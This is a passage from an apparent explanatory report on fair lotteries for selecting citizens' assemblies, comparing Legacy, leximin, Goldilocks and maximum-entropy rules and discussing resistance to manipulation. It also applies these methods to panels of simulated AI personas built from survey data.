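The eight-volunteer example takes two rounds. With the volunteers numbered within each type, the search starts with the panels a1–d, a2–d, a3–d and b1–c1. None of these includes b2 or c2, so the smallest chance of selection is 0. In the first round, b2 and c2 each get a weight of 1/2 and everyone else gets 0, so every listed panel has a total weight of 0. The search then finds b2–c2, which has a total weight of 1, and adds it. The best lottery over the five panels gives each a probability of 1/5, which raises the smallest chance to 1/5. In the second round, one suitable set of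 weights is 1/5 for each young volunteer and 0 for each old one. Every feasible panel has exactly one young member, so its total weight is 1/5. The search finds no panel with a higher total and stops, without having used b1–c2 or b2–c1.

Stopping there is safe because the volunteers' weights, which sum to 1, limit how high any lottery can raise the smallest selection probability. Multiplying each volunteer's selection probability by her weight and adding the results gives a weighted average of the probabilities, so the smallest probability cannot exceed it. This average is also the average total weight of the panel that the lottery draws, so it cannot exceed the largest total weight of any feasible panel. If that largest total is 1/5, no lottery over feasible panels can give everyone more than a 1/5 chance of selection.

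Leximin repeats the maximin procedure. A volunteer whose dual variable is positive at the end of the first run has the minimum chance in every optimal lottery, so the program fixes her chance at that value. It then maximizes the smallest chance among the remaining volunteers, fixes more chances in the same way, and repeats until every volunteer's chance is fixed.

The software guide *Committee Selection Algorithms* (Sortition Foundation, 2026) describes how the program builds a good starting list of panels. In each round it looks for the panel whose members have the highest total weight, then multiplies those members' weights by 0.8 so that the next search favours other people. Then, for each volunteer who isn't yet on a listed panel, it searches for a panel that includes them. Any volunteers who fit on no feasible panel have no chance of a seat, and the program leaves them out when it calculates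 the minimum chance.

### Why even one panel can be hard to find

Step 3 is the slow part because finding any feasible panel is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to be fast for every pool, and most computer scientists believe none exists. De Azevedo and Gölz note that three attributes are enough to cause the difficulty. Suppose region, occupation and age band each have 30 values, and the quotas require a panel of 30 in which each value appears exactly once. Finding that panel is a form of exact cover, a standard NP-hard puzzle in which pieces must fill a board without overlapping. An early choice that looks harmless may make the last seat impossible to fill, and the organisers may have no way to notice until then.

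NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, however, and real assemblies are usually easier because their quotas leave some slack and most attributes have only a few values. The program represents each volunteer by a variable that is 1 if she is on the panel and 0 if not, and writes the quotas as inequalities on sums of these variables. This is an integer program, and commercial and free solvers for such problems have been refined for decades. A solver typically begins by allowing fractions of a person, which makes the problem easy, and uses the answer to rule out large families of panels at once. In the *Nature* paper, the full leximin calculation on an ordinary laptop took between one second and seven minutes for nine assemblies and 67 minutes for the tenth, which hardly matters when recruiting takes weeks.

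Sometimes the quotas are impossible to meet with the volunteers available. The Sortition Foundation's program then suggests the smallest change to the quotas that would make a panel possible. It gives lowering a minimum from one seat to none three times the weight of raising a maximum by one, so it is less likely to suggest removing a group's only guaranteed seat.

### What the lottery changed in ten assemblies

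Before adopting leximin, the Sortition Foundation used a method that researchers call Legacy, which fills the seats one at a time. At each step, it divides the number of seats each group still needs to reach its minimum by the number of eligible volunteers left in that group. It then picks a random member of the group with the highest ratio. When a group reaches its maximum, the method removes the group's remaining members from the pool. If the quotas can no longer be met, it starts again.

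Each step is sensible, but nobody controls the resulting chances. Among the eight volunteers, the old and the rural start with the highest ratio of seats to people, one to three. If Legacy begins with the old, it picks d a third of the time. One of the three young urban volunteers, the a's, then takes the other seat, so each a has a 1/9 chance. Everyone else has a 1/3 chance. Starting with the rural volunteers gives the same result. Maximin raises each a's chance to 1/5.

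Flanigan and colleagues compared the two methods on the pools and quotas of ten real assemblies, recruited by six organisations in Europe and North America. They estimated Legacy's probabilities by running it 10,000 times on each, so its figures in the table are upper limits with 99 percent confidence. The leximin figures are exact. An equal share is k/n.

| Organiser | Pool | Seats | Equal share | Smallest chance, Legacy | Smallest chance, leximin |
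|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | 0.11% | 4.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
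| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| Of By For | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% | 4.7% |

In eight of the ten assemblies, Legacy gave at least one volunteer a roughly one in 300 chance of selection or less. Leximin raised the smallest chance in those eight to between 2.4 and 8.6 percent. Across all ten, the smallest chance under Leximin was between 26 and 65 percent of an equal share, with a median of 49 percent. Selection chances changed least in the MASS LBP assembly because its quotas ruled out relatively few panels.

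Leximin was bound to win on this measure because no method can produce a larger minimum, so the useful findings are the size of the gap and the number of people affected. In the median assembly, 46 percent of the pool had a smaller chance of selection under Legacy than the least likely person had under leximin. Leximin also did better on the Gini coefficient, which it does not optimise. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same chance and approaches 100 percent when a few people have nearly all of it. It was between 5 and 16 percentage points lower under leximin in every assembly except MASS LBP, where the difference was negligible. Legacy was the only earlier method with a complete public specification, so we don't know how large the gain would be over other organisations' methods.

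The people whom Legacy nearly excluded tended to have several attributes that were each over-represented in the pool, like the young urban volunteers in the example. Even if such people volunteer more often, that can't make up for the lowest chances of selection. In the median assembly, the smallest chance under Legacy was less than a hundredth of the average. To make up for that, a person would have to volunteer more than 100 times as readily as the average invitee, which is impossible when 2 to 5 percent of invitees volunteer.

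The quotas did not always require the exclusion, either. Suppose a pool has 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman, and a panel of 200 needs at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. Drawing 100 women and 100 men at random meets every quota and gives everyone a 10 percent chance of selection. Legacy fills the first 198 seats by alternating between liberals and men, so the conservative woman cannot get any of those seats, and her chance of selection is about 0.2 percent at best.

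### Who is owed an equal chance

One argument for equal chances is that everyone has the same claim to a seat on an assembly, a scarce public office, so a fair procedure gives everyone the same chance of getting one. Another appeals to democratic equality, the idea that a political process should give each person's views equal consideration. The sociologist Fredrik Engelstad called this kind of equality the strongest normative argument for sortition. Flanigan and colleagues wrote in a 2020 paper that people who know they have the same chance as anyone else are assured of an equal say.

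These arguments concern everyone in the population, whereas maximin and leximin compare only volunteers' chances of selection. The difference matters in the brief's climate example, where people who are "not very concerned" make up 18 percent of the population but only 50 of the 1,000 volunteers for 100 seats. Suppose the organisers invited 20,000 people, including 3,600 from this group. If every volunteer has the same chance, the group gets about five seats, and its invited members have an average chance of 0.14 percent of joining the panel, compared with 0.58 percent for everyone else invited. If a quota instead gives the group 18 seats, volunteers' chances become unequal, but the average chance for those invited is 0.5 percent in both groups.

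An assembly's recommendations affect people who were too busy or too uninterested to come, and a panel drawn from the keenest people would neglect them. This is a good reason to let quotas override equality among volunteers. Someone who cares about equal opportunity could object that people who decline an invitation have already had their opportunity, so it is the volunteers who are treated unfairly. That objection would be persuasive if a seat mainly benefited the person who holds it. Inequality beyond what the quotas require is still unjustified, because it benefits nobody outside the assembly.

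On an AI panel, however, a value profile has no interest in serving, so it isn't owed an equal chance of selection. If anyone has a claim, it is the people whose views the profile describes.

The policy brief by Flanigan and colleagues also gives three practical reasons for keeping chances close to equal: to avoid shutting out people with certain characteristics, to reduce envy among volunteers, and to reduce the temptation to lie about one's attributes. These reasons don't all favour the same rule. Avoiding exclusion requires raising the smallest chances, while reducing envy may require limiting the largest, since a volunteer who is almost certain of a seat is an obvious target of envy.

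### What maximin leaves open

If the smallest chance of selection under maximin is 5 percent, no other method that respects the same quotas can give every volunteer more than 5 percent. This guarantee depends on the quotas, which the organisers chose. Tighter quotas usually lower the minimum, so a low figure may reflect a badly skewed pool or quotas on too many attributes. Loosening the quotas would raise the minimum but make the panel less representative.

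Maximin also gives the worst-off volunteers absolute priority, however much this lowers other people's chances. One alternative, Nash welfare, maximizes the product of all the selection probabilities. Among the eight volunteers it sets q at 1/2, so each a has a probability of 1/6, each b and c has 1/4, and d has 1/2. Switching to maximin raises the three a's from 1/6 to 1/5 but lowers the four b's and c's from 1/4 to 1/5. Neither outcome is obviously fairer. Maximin makes most sense when the main danger is near-exclusion, as it was under Legacy, and less sense once everyone has a reasonable chance.

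Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, note that leximin raises the lowest selection probabilities without regard to the highest, so some volunteers can be certain of a seat. Their rule, Goldilocks, limits both extremes.

A less obvious problem is that maximin pushes panels to the limits of their quotas. Suppose the climate example has a quota of 16 to 20 seats for the 50 "not very concerned" volunteers. The other 950 have the smaller chances of selection, averaging 82/950 (8.6 percent) if the 50 get 18 seats and 84/950 (8.8 percent) if they get 16. If this is the only quota, maximin therefore gives the smaller group exactly 16 seats every time, two fewer than its share of the population. The brief suggests requiring an average of 18 across the lottery while still allowing individual panels to vary. In this example, that would lower the smallest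 chance by only 0.2 percentage points.

Lotteries with the same selection probabilities can differ in who serves together. In the lottery that column generation found for the eight volunteers, b1 always serves with c1 and b2 always with c2. Another lottery could mix the pairs without changing anyone's chance of selection. De Azevedo and Gölz point out that column generation typically uses few panels, which can make the selection of several volunteers strongly correlated. They add that the choice among the many equivalent lotteries depends on details of the software, and they propose choosing the most random one, the lottery with the highest entropy.

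### Whether equal chances produce a representative panel

If nobody declined an invitation, organisers could draw the panel directly from the population and give everyone the same chance. *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?* (Ebadian, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) measures how representative such a panel would be without quotas. It assumes a distance between any two people, which is small if one would represent the other well. How well a panel represents someone depends on her distance to the r-th closest member. If r is 1, she needs only one member who is like her, and if r is more than half the panel, she needs a majority. The score is the sum of everyone's distances for the best possible panel, divided by the average sum for a random one. A score of 1 means that random panels are as good as the best, and a score near 0 means that they are far worse.

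When people need a majority, equal chances work fairly well. Whatever the distances, the score is at least

½ × (k − r + 1)/k

With 40 seats and r = 21, this comes to 0.25, so the average total cost is at most four times the lowest possible. Any two majorities of a panel share a member, so no panel can have a majority close to each of two people who are far apart. Even the best panel therefore has a high cost in a divided population, and a random one cannot be too much worse.

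When people need only a few members like themselves, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, suppose two distant villages have 90 and 10 residents, and neighbours are interchangeable. The best panel of two has one person from each village and a cost of 0. If everyone has an equal chance of selection, that chance is 2 percent, so the small village gets 0.2 seats on average and has no representative at least 80 percent of the time. A panel chosen this way therefore has a positive cost on average, and because the best panel's cost is 0, the score is 0. Ebadian and colleagues proved that whenever r is at most half the panel, every method with exactly equal chances can fail in this way.

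A score of 0 may be less bad in practice than it sounds, because when the best panel has a cost of zero, a panel with any cost at all scores 0. Ebadian and colleagues also tested random panels on American census data and a British social survey, calculating distances from people's recorded attributes with random weights. Random panels usually scored above 0.5, even for small values of r. They fell below that only on the American data, when r was close to the size of the panel. It is uncertain how well these distances match people's own sense of who represents them.

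Whether a panel can be both representative and fair therefore depends partly on its job. Members who will vote need enough allies, and giving everyone an equal chance of selection suits that reasonably well. If the aim is for somebody to raise each important objection, one person from the small village is enough, but she may need a much larger chance of selection than anyone in the large one. Ebadian and colleagues offer a compromise that starts with the best panel and replaces some members with randomly chosen people. This guarantees everyone a chance of at least r/n and keeps the average total cost within r + 1 times the minimum.

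All of this assumes that everyone drawn will serve, so it does not justify a plain lottery over a skewed pool of volunteers. Under the same assumption, *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2025) presents a method that gives everyone an equal chance of selection and comes within a constant factor of the best achievable proportional representation on every panel. Its standard for representation, the core, protects groups large enough to claim seats by their numbers, but does not guarantee every village a seat. On a panel of two for 100 people, each seat corresponds to 50 residents, so a village of 10 is too small to claim one.

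## Other ways to draw the panel: entropy, manipulation and public lotteries

Leximin determines each volunteer's chance of serving, but not who serves together. For the eight volunteers, column generation produced a lottery that used only two of the four b–c pairs, each with probability 1/5, so b1 never serves with c2. Giving all four pairs a probability of 1/10 keeps everyone's chance of serving the same and lets any b serve with any c.

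The difference matters if the organisers failed to record a relevant trait. c1 and c2 are both recorded as old and urban, but if c2 is a landlord and b1 a tenant, only the four-pair lottery could bring that landlord and tenant together on a panel.

### Limiting the largest chance

Organisers may also reject the maximin chances themselves, because these make d three times as likely to serve as anyone else. The table gives the chances under maximin and three alternatives.

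| Rule | Each a | Each b or c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Goldilocks | 0.144 | 0.283 | 0.433 |
| Uniform draw from the seven feasible panels | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.429 |
| Minimax | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Minimax makes the largest chance of selection as small as possible. If q is again the chance of an a–d pair, d has a chance of q and each b and c has (1 − q)/2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 1/3. This leaves each a with a chance of 1/9, the same as under Legacy. Minimax did worse on real pools. In eight of the nine that Baharav and Flanigan tested, it left at least one volunteer with no chance of a seat or almost none.

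Their own rule, Goldilocks, picks the lottery that minimises

(largest chance)/(k/n) + γ × (k/n)/(smallest chance)

where k/n is an equal share and γ sets how much the smallest chance counts relative to the largest. Both ratios equal 1 when everyone has the same chance, and they grow as the extremes move away from k/n. For the eight volunteers k/n is 1/4. With γ = 1, and with q between 1/3 and 3/5, the largest chance is q and the smallest is q/3, so the score is 4q + 3/(4q). It is lowest at q = √3/4, or about 0.433.

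On seven of the nine real pools, Goldilocks came within 10 percent of both the highest achievable smallest chance and the lowest achievable largest chance. On four of those seven, the quotas forced somebody's chance up to 1, so the largest chance was the same under every rule. The pool with the widest gap between the rules is more informative. Leximin's largest chance there was 3.5 times the lowest achievable, while Goldilocks's was 1.38 times, but Goldilocks's smallest chance was only 70 percent of leximin's.

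### Drawing uniformly from all feasible panels

The uniform draw nearly matches Goldilocks in the table, but only by coincidence, because it ignores each person's chance of selection. It gives each of the seven feasible panels a probability of 1/7. Each a is on one of these panels, each b or c is on two, and d is on three.

This is the lottery with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a draw is:

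H = − sum of λ(P) × log₂ λ(P) over all feasible panels P

Column generation's lottery gives each of five panels a 1/5 chance, so its entropy is 2.32 bits. Spreading the b–c pairs evenly while keeping individual selection chances the same raises the entropy to 2.72 bits. The uniform draw has an entropy of 2.81 bits.

De Azevedo and Gölz give several reasons to want high entropy. An unpredictable panel is harder to bribe in advance. Only one lottery has the highest entropy, so once the organisers have justified their quotas, no choices are left to them or the software. Volunteers with identical attributes also have the same chance of serving alongside any third person, which is not true of b1 and b2 under column generation. The procedure is also easy to explain. The organisers draw k volunteers at random, check the quotas, and start again until a group passes.

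Among the eight volunteers, 7 of the 28 pairs pass, so this takes four tries on average. In a real pool it would be hopelessly slow. The algorithm of de Azevedo and Gölz produces the same result faster by counting panels with dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. It goes through the volunteers in order and keeps a tally, z, of the seats filled so far for each attribute value. The number of ways to complete the panel from volunteer i onwards is

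ways(i, z) = ways(i + 1, z with i added) + ways(i + 1, z)

The first term counts the panels that include volunteer i, and the second counts those that leave her out. To draw a panel, the program considers each volunteer in turn and includes her with a probability equal to the first term's share of the total. Of the seven panels, one contains a1, so she is included with probability 1/7. If she isn't, six panels remain, and a2 is included with probability 1/6. If all three a's are left out, four panels remain, and b1 is on two of them, so her probability is 1/2. Every panel has a 1/7 chance of being drawn.

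The difficulty is the number of possible tallies, which could reach about 30²⁰, or 3 × 10²⁹, even for a smaller assembly with 30 seats and 20 attribute values. De Azevedo and Gölz reduce the number by handling identical volunteers together and by working through the pool one region at a time, so that the program only has to track the current region's seats. They also do a first count using only a few of the attributes. The program drops any partial panel that cannot meet the quotas for those attributes, since it could not meet the full set either.

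When the program still can't include every quota in the count, it uses rejection sampling. It draws groups that meet the counted quotas and discards any that break the others. For the eight volunteers, counting only the age quotas leaves 15 pairs, of which seven also have one urban and one rural member. The program is equally likely to draw any of the 15, so it is also equally likely to end up with any of the seven.

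An organiser who wants leximin's chances can keep them for every volunteer and maximise entropy subject to that constraint. Every volunteer then has a weight, and a panel's probability is proportional to the product of its members' weights. In the eight-volunteer example, giving d a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1 is enough. Each a–d pair has a product of 2 and each b–c pair has a product of 1. These products add up to 10, so the probabilities are 1/5 for each a–d pair and 1/10 for each b–c pair. For a real pool, the program has to search for the weights. It draws many panels, compares how often each volunteer appears with her target, adjusts the weights and repeats.

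### Results on real pools

De Azevedo and Gölz tried their algorithms on 86 real selection problems, mostly from organisations in Britain, Canada and Australia. The uniform version drew a panel for 78 of them. The eight problems where it failed all had at least eight attributes, and most had large panels. The version with prescribed chances is slower and, with leximin's chances as the target, produced results for 48 problems.

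On the 47 problems that all the methods could handle, the volunteers' chances were as follows.

| | Legacy | Maximum entropy | Goldilocks | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest chance, average | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.080 |
| Smallest chance, median | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Largest chance, average | 0.876 | 0.909 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| Gini coefficient, average | 0.505 | 0.478 | 0.443 | 0.441 |

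Maximum entropy looks worse on the medians than on the averages. In the median problem, the volunteer least likely to be selected had a 0.8 percent chance under maximum entropy, less than a sixth of the figure under leximin. An organiser who adopted leximin to prevent near-exclusion would bring much of it back by switching to a uniform draw.

In exchange, the uniform draw offers variety within the panel. Quotas on single attributes don't control how those attributes combine, so de Azevedo and Gölz counted the distinct combinations in each panel, on a scale adjusted for comparison between methods. Over 39 problems, the uniform draw averaged 0.914 and leximin by column generation averaged 0.823. They also measured how much knowing a member's value on one attribute helps to predict another, since high predictability indicates that the panel consists of a few stock types. The median was 0.143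 for the uniform draw and 0.168 for leximin.

When De Azevedo and Gölz kept leximin's chances as the target but maximised entropy, the two figures were 0.910 and 0.145, almost as good as the uniform draw's. They conclude that column generation, not leximin's chances, causes the loss of variety. They suspect that the panels column generation searches for tend to be less varied than average. Their evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because they accepted runs with as few as two rounds of adjustment, and such runs may still be close to the uniform draw.

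They also tested what happens to an attribute that has no quotas. For each problem they deleted the quotas on one attribute, such as age, ran the selection, and calculated the chance that the panel would still meet them. In many cases column generation had a chance of exactly zero, because none of the few panels in its lottery met the deleted quotas. The maximum-entropy lotteries give every feasible panel some probability, so their chance is never zero if a suitable panel exists, though it can be tiny. The test is strict, since missing one age group by one seat counts as failure. But it is directly relevant to attributes that the organisers forgot or could not measure, because a lottery confined to a few panels can have no chance of producing the right balance on them.

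### Lying about an attribute

Organisers usually rely on volunteers to describe themselves, and quotas give some volunteers a reason to lie. Suppose a1, who is young and urban, claims to be old and rural. The pool now appears to contain two people of each type, and maximin gives everyone a 1/4 chance of selection. The lie raises a1's chance from 1/5 to 1/4 and lowers d's from 3/5 to 1/4. If the draw picks a1, the panel consists of two young urban people while appearing to meet every quota.

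In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023) measure three harms that result when volunteers lie about which group they belong to: the liar's gain, an honest volunteer's loss and the seats one group takes from another. In their example, a climate panel of ten reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about the climate, but only four of the 100 volunteers belong to that group. A concerned volunteer who tells the truth has an 8/96 chance of selection, or about 8 percent. If she claims to be less concerned, she competes with four people for two seats and her chance rises to 40 percent. No lottery that fills the quotas and treats members of a group alike can remove this incentive to lie, because members of a group with few volunteers for its seats must have better odds.

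Lotteries differ in how much a volunteer can gain by lying. Flanigan and colleagues proved that under leximin a single lie can raise a volunteer's chance of selection from 0 to 1, however large the pool. For example, a panel might have to be half young and half old, and half urban and half rural, while the pool is mostly young urban people, with some young rural and old urban people but nobody old and rural. Each young urban member would need an old rural one to balance her, so none of the young urban majority can serve. If one of them claims to be old and rural, the others can serve, but only on panels that include her. Their chances are the lowest in the pool, and leximin raises the lowest chances as far as it can, so it puts her on every panel.

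Minimax avoids this because it penalises high chances of selection. The most a liar can gain under minimax shrinks in proportion to k/n as the pool grows, as long as the organisers could fill a panel entirely from types that are common in the pool. No rule can guarantee a faster decline. The proof only requires quotas to be met on average over many draws. De Azevedo and Gölz proved the same rate for maximum entropy with quotas that bind on every panel. Baharav and Flanigan showed that if c people lie, the most any of them can gain under Goldilocks shrinks in proportion to √c/n when every type in the pool is common. Under leximin, the gain can be as large as c/n, which does not shrink if liars are a fixed share of the pool.

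These theorems apply to very large pools and don't establish how the rules rank in small ones. Among the eight volunteers, all four rules give a1 a chance of 1/4 after the lie. The gain is smallest under maximin, at 0.05, because a1's chance before the lie was highest there. It is 0.11 under the uniform draw and 0.14 under minimax. The guarantee for maximum entropy needs an especially large pool. The proof caps anyone's chance at k/(κᵏ × n) for k seats and n people, where κ is roughly the share of the pool that each common type makes up. With 40 seats and κ = 0.1, the cap stays above 1, and so rules out nothing, until the pool has more than 4 × 10⁴¹ people.

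Flanigan and colleagues tested the practical risk on eight real pools, which they enlarged by copying every volunteer. They let one person claim the most under-represented value of every attribute. As the pools grew, leximin remained highly vulnerable to this lie, while the possible gain from it under minimax fell quickly. Baharav and Flanigan used the same lie and found Goldilocks much harder to exploit than maximin, although in one pool the difference appeared only after they doubled the number of volunteers.

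Nobody has measured how often people lie in practice. Practitioners told Baharav and Flanigan that those who do usually claim to belong to a more marginalised group, act alone and choose attributes that are hard to check. Quotas on opinions do most to balance a panel's views, but they are also the easiest to exploit, because an organiser can ask for proof of age or address but not of indifference to climate change. Dropping a quota on a badly skewed attribute would reduce the incentive to lie but bring back the skew. Recruiting a larger pool avoids that trade-off, and Flanigan and colleagues estimate that even doubling today's pools would help substantially.

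### Drawing the panel in public

Whichever rule the organisers use, onlookers see only a computer producing a list of names. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), studied a way to let onlookers check the draw. The organisers publish 1,000 feasible panels, numbered 000 to 999, with code numbers in place of names, and then use lottery balls to draw the three digits of the chosen panel. A volunteer who finds her code number on 52 of the panels knows that she has a 5.2 percent chance of being selected, without having to understand the algorithm. The organisation Of By For selected an assembly in Michigan this way in 2020.

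A printed list introduces rounding error, because each panel's probability in a list of m panels must be a multiple of 1/m. A list of ten reproduces the maximin chances for the eight volunteers exactly, with each a–d pair printed twice and each b–c pair once. A list of eight cannot do this because it has only eight places for five young people, so at least one of them appears only once and her chance falls from 0.2 to 0.125.

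Flanigan and colleagues proved that, for panels of k seats, there is always a list of m panels that keeps every volunteer's chance of selection within k/m of its target. For 40 seats and 1,000 panels, that is 0.04, which could remove most of a typical smallest chance under leximin. But on 11 real pools, the best lists of 1,000 panels lowered the smallest chance by at most 0.0021. Baharav and Flanigan found the chances under Goldilocks similarly easy to preserve.

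Maximum entropy suits a printed list less well because it spreads probability over far more panels than anyone could print, so the organisers can print only a random sample. De Azevedo and Gölz calculate that for 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 printed panels, every volunteer's chance on the list will be within 2.5 percentage points of their true chance, with 99 percent confidence. By the same formula, a list of 1,000 panels is accurate only to within 7.8 points. Someone whose true chance is 0.8 percent would learn little from either list. Sampling doesn't make the procedure less random, because drawing a random list and then one panel from it is equivalent to drawing one panel directly. But the public sees only the second draw and has to trust that the organisers didn't print several lists and keep the one they preferred.

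### What these properties are worth for an AI panel

Some difficulties disappear when the panel is small. If the chatbot company has 50 value profiles for its six seats, there are 15,890,700 possible panels, and a computer can check every one against the quotas. The company can then draw uniformly from those that pass and explain the procedure in a sentence. Protection against bribery also matters little when the panel members are AI agents.

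Variety among panels matters more here than in a human assembly, because the company can convene the panel a thousand times. Over that many runs, a profile takes part in a share of discussions roughly equal to its selection probability. If the lottery used only a few panels, some profiles would never meet in any of the thousand discussions, and the company might mistake the effect of which profiles were grouped together for a stable result. Maximum entropy avoids this, whether or not the selection probabilities are prescribed.

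How much a selection rule needs to resist lying depends on where the profiles come from. Someone who lies about their age or job to join a citizens' assembly may be found out when they turn up, but someone who submits a profile never appears in person and could submit ten. If the company invites the public to send in profiles and announces its quotas in advance, it should prefer a rule that limits the largest chance any profile can have of being selected, and it needs some way to verify who submitted each one. If it takes the profiles from a survey that people answered before the panel was planned, they had no reason to tailor their answers to the quotas.

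The designer is then the more likely manipulator. Suppose a designer wants one particular panel out of seven equally likely ones. An honest draw produces it 14 percent of the time, but a designer who can privately make ten draws and report only one will get it 79 percent of the time, and the result will look as random as any other.

A published seed can prevent this. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, so anyone with the same seed, pool, quotas and software can repeat the draw and get the same panel. But a designer could still try hundreds of seeds and publish the one that gives the most convenient panel. To prevent that, the company should first publish the pool, the quota list and the program, then take the seed from something it does not control, such as the next national lottery result. It should also say in advance how many panels it will draw and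 which discussions will count.

The pool has to be public because a designer can add profiles to favor an outlook. Adding one more young urban profile to the eight raises the chance that this outlook gets a seat from 3/7 to 1/2 under the uniform draw and from 3/5 to 2/3 under maximin, though the chance stays at 1/3 under minimax. The quota list has to be public because changing a limit by one seat can remove an unwelcome panel from the draw. Publication lets outsiders see and object to such choices, but it does not stop the designer from making them.

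## Applying the lottery to AI: real people, opinion clusters and invented personas

A lottery for a citizens' assembly selects people, while a lottery for an AI panel selects profiles. Profiles have no claim to a fair chance themselves, and a designer can create more of them by describing the same outlook again. Anyone who wants a fair lottery over profiles must therefore first decide whose chances it should equalise.

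Suppose 900 of 1,000 people hold outlook P, the other 100 hold outlook Q, and the panel has ten seats. If every person has the same chance of a seat, 1 in 100, P gets nine seats on average and Q gets one. If the designer instead writes one profile for each outlook and treats the two profiles alike, each outlook gets five seats. If the designer then splits P into nine nearly identical profiles, perhaps because its supporters give slightly different reasons, there are ten profiles with one seat each, and P gets nine seats again.

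| Candidates, all treated alike | Seats for P | Seats for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 9 | 1 |
| One profile of P, one of Q | 5 | 5 |
| Nine profiles of P, one of Q | 9 | 1 |
| One profile of P, nine of Q | 1 | 9 |
| Nine profiles of each | 5 | 5 |

Everyone's opinion is the same in every row, so fairness among profiles depends on how the designer has divided them. Leximin can't correct this because it uses the list of candidates as given, and every row would count as perfectly equal under it.

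One solution is for people to hold the claims to seats. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for a chatbot that consults simulated people before it answers a contentious question. The system simulates a random sample of the population, say 1,000 people, and picks about ten of them for each question. With n people and k seats, a group that agrees closely enough can claim ℓ seats if it has at least ℓ × n/k members. In the example, n/k is 100, so the supporters of P can claim nine seats and those of Q one. Two simulated people who give the same answer still count as two candidates, so the number of ways to describe their shared view makes no difference.

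This only works if the designer knows how many people stand behind each profile, and that depends on where the pool comes from.

### Records of real people

The simplest pool has one entry per person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 US adults, with quotas on age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, and the transcript, 6,491 words on average, became the instructions for an agent. Each agent stands for one person, so the splitting problem doesn't arise. The recruiters decide how many people each group has in the pool when they set the quotas. As with assemblies, the pool is biased because it contains only people who were willing to take part, which here meant talking to a machine for two hours and then filling in surveys.

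Surveys usually give each respondent a weight, a number that makes the kinds of people who rarely answer count for more. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) is a software library for deliberation among AI agents that uses these weights to set the odds in a lottery. It draws a respondent from the American National Election Studies, a long-running US election survey, and writes a persona from that person's demographics and political positions. A respondent with a weight of 2 is four times as likely to be drawn as one with a weight of 0.5, because she represents four times as many Americans.

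A respondent's chance of selection thus depends on how large a slice of the population the survey's statisticians decide that respondent represents. Their weights correct only for the characteristics they considered and can't add an outlook that no respondent had. Users of Plurals can also narrow the draw, for instance to liberals or to Californians under 40, and the panel then represents only that group.

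Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the system mainly on persuasion. Simulated focus groups of conservatives or liberals helped write ideas for a solar panel company, a charter school and a homeless shelter. Real people with the same politics compared these ideas with a single model's and preferred the focus groups' in 88, 69 and 66 percent of trials. The results show that the groups could write for a particular audience, but not whether a panel drawn by survey weight reaches the conclusions the public would.

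### Clusters found in opinion data

A designer with survey data can also sort the respondents into groups with similar opinions and write one profile per group. *The Deliberative Deficit* created its value profiles this way. On each of three topics, an algorithm divided the members of a real citizens' assembly into five clusters by how they had rated statements about the topic. A language model then described each cluster, and each description got one of the panel's five seats.

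The clusters varied widely in size. In an assembly of 29 people on energy, they had 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 members, so the three smallest clusters held 60 percent of the seats with 17 percent of the people. On Swiss healthcare, one person was the only member of her cluster and got the same representation as a cluster of 21. Giving each cluster equal representation was reasonable in an experiment that tested whether varied instructions would make agents less alike, but it would have been hard to defend if the five agents had voted on a policy for the assembly.

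The designer can count how many survey respondents belong to each cluster and allocate seats in proportion. But the designer chooses the number of clusters. If the designer asks for five, the k-means algorithm returns five, whether or not opinion falls into five camps. The clusters also depend on which statements the survey includes, because people who differ on something it left out may end up in the same cluster.

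Writing the profiles introduces another bias. Each description was based on the five statements where the cluster differed most from the assembly's average, so it left out what its members shared with everyone else. On a measure of distance between survey answers, the agents started out at 27.7, compared with about 18.8 for real assembly members. Giving tiny clusters full seats probably added to that gap.

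### Personas generated from statistics

When no suitable records exist, a designer can start from population statistics and have a language model invent the people. Anthis and colleagues sampled characteristics such as age, gender and occupation in their US proportions and had a model write a life story for each combination. They used these personas as stand-ins while developing their system, not to predict what people would do.

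A pool of personas based on statistics isn't necessarily proportional to the population. The 640 Korean personas in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* include four for each of 160 combinations of sex, age, education and region, regardless of how many Koreans belong to each. This hardly affected the study's comparisons, which it made group by group, and reweighting the personas barely changed the results. But a plain lottery over the 640 would give a rare combination as many seats as a common one, as in the five-and-five outcome, but with census categories instead of outlooks.

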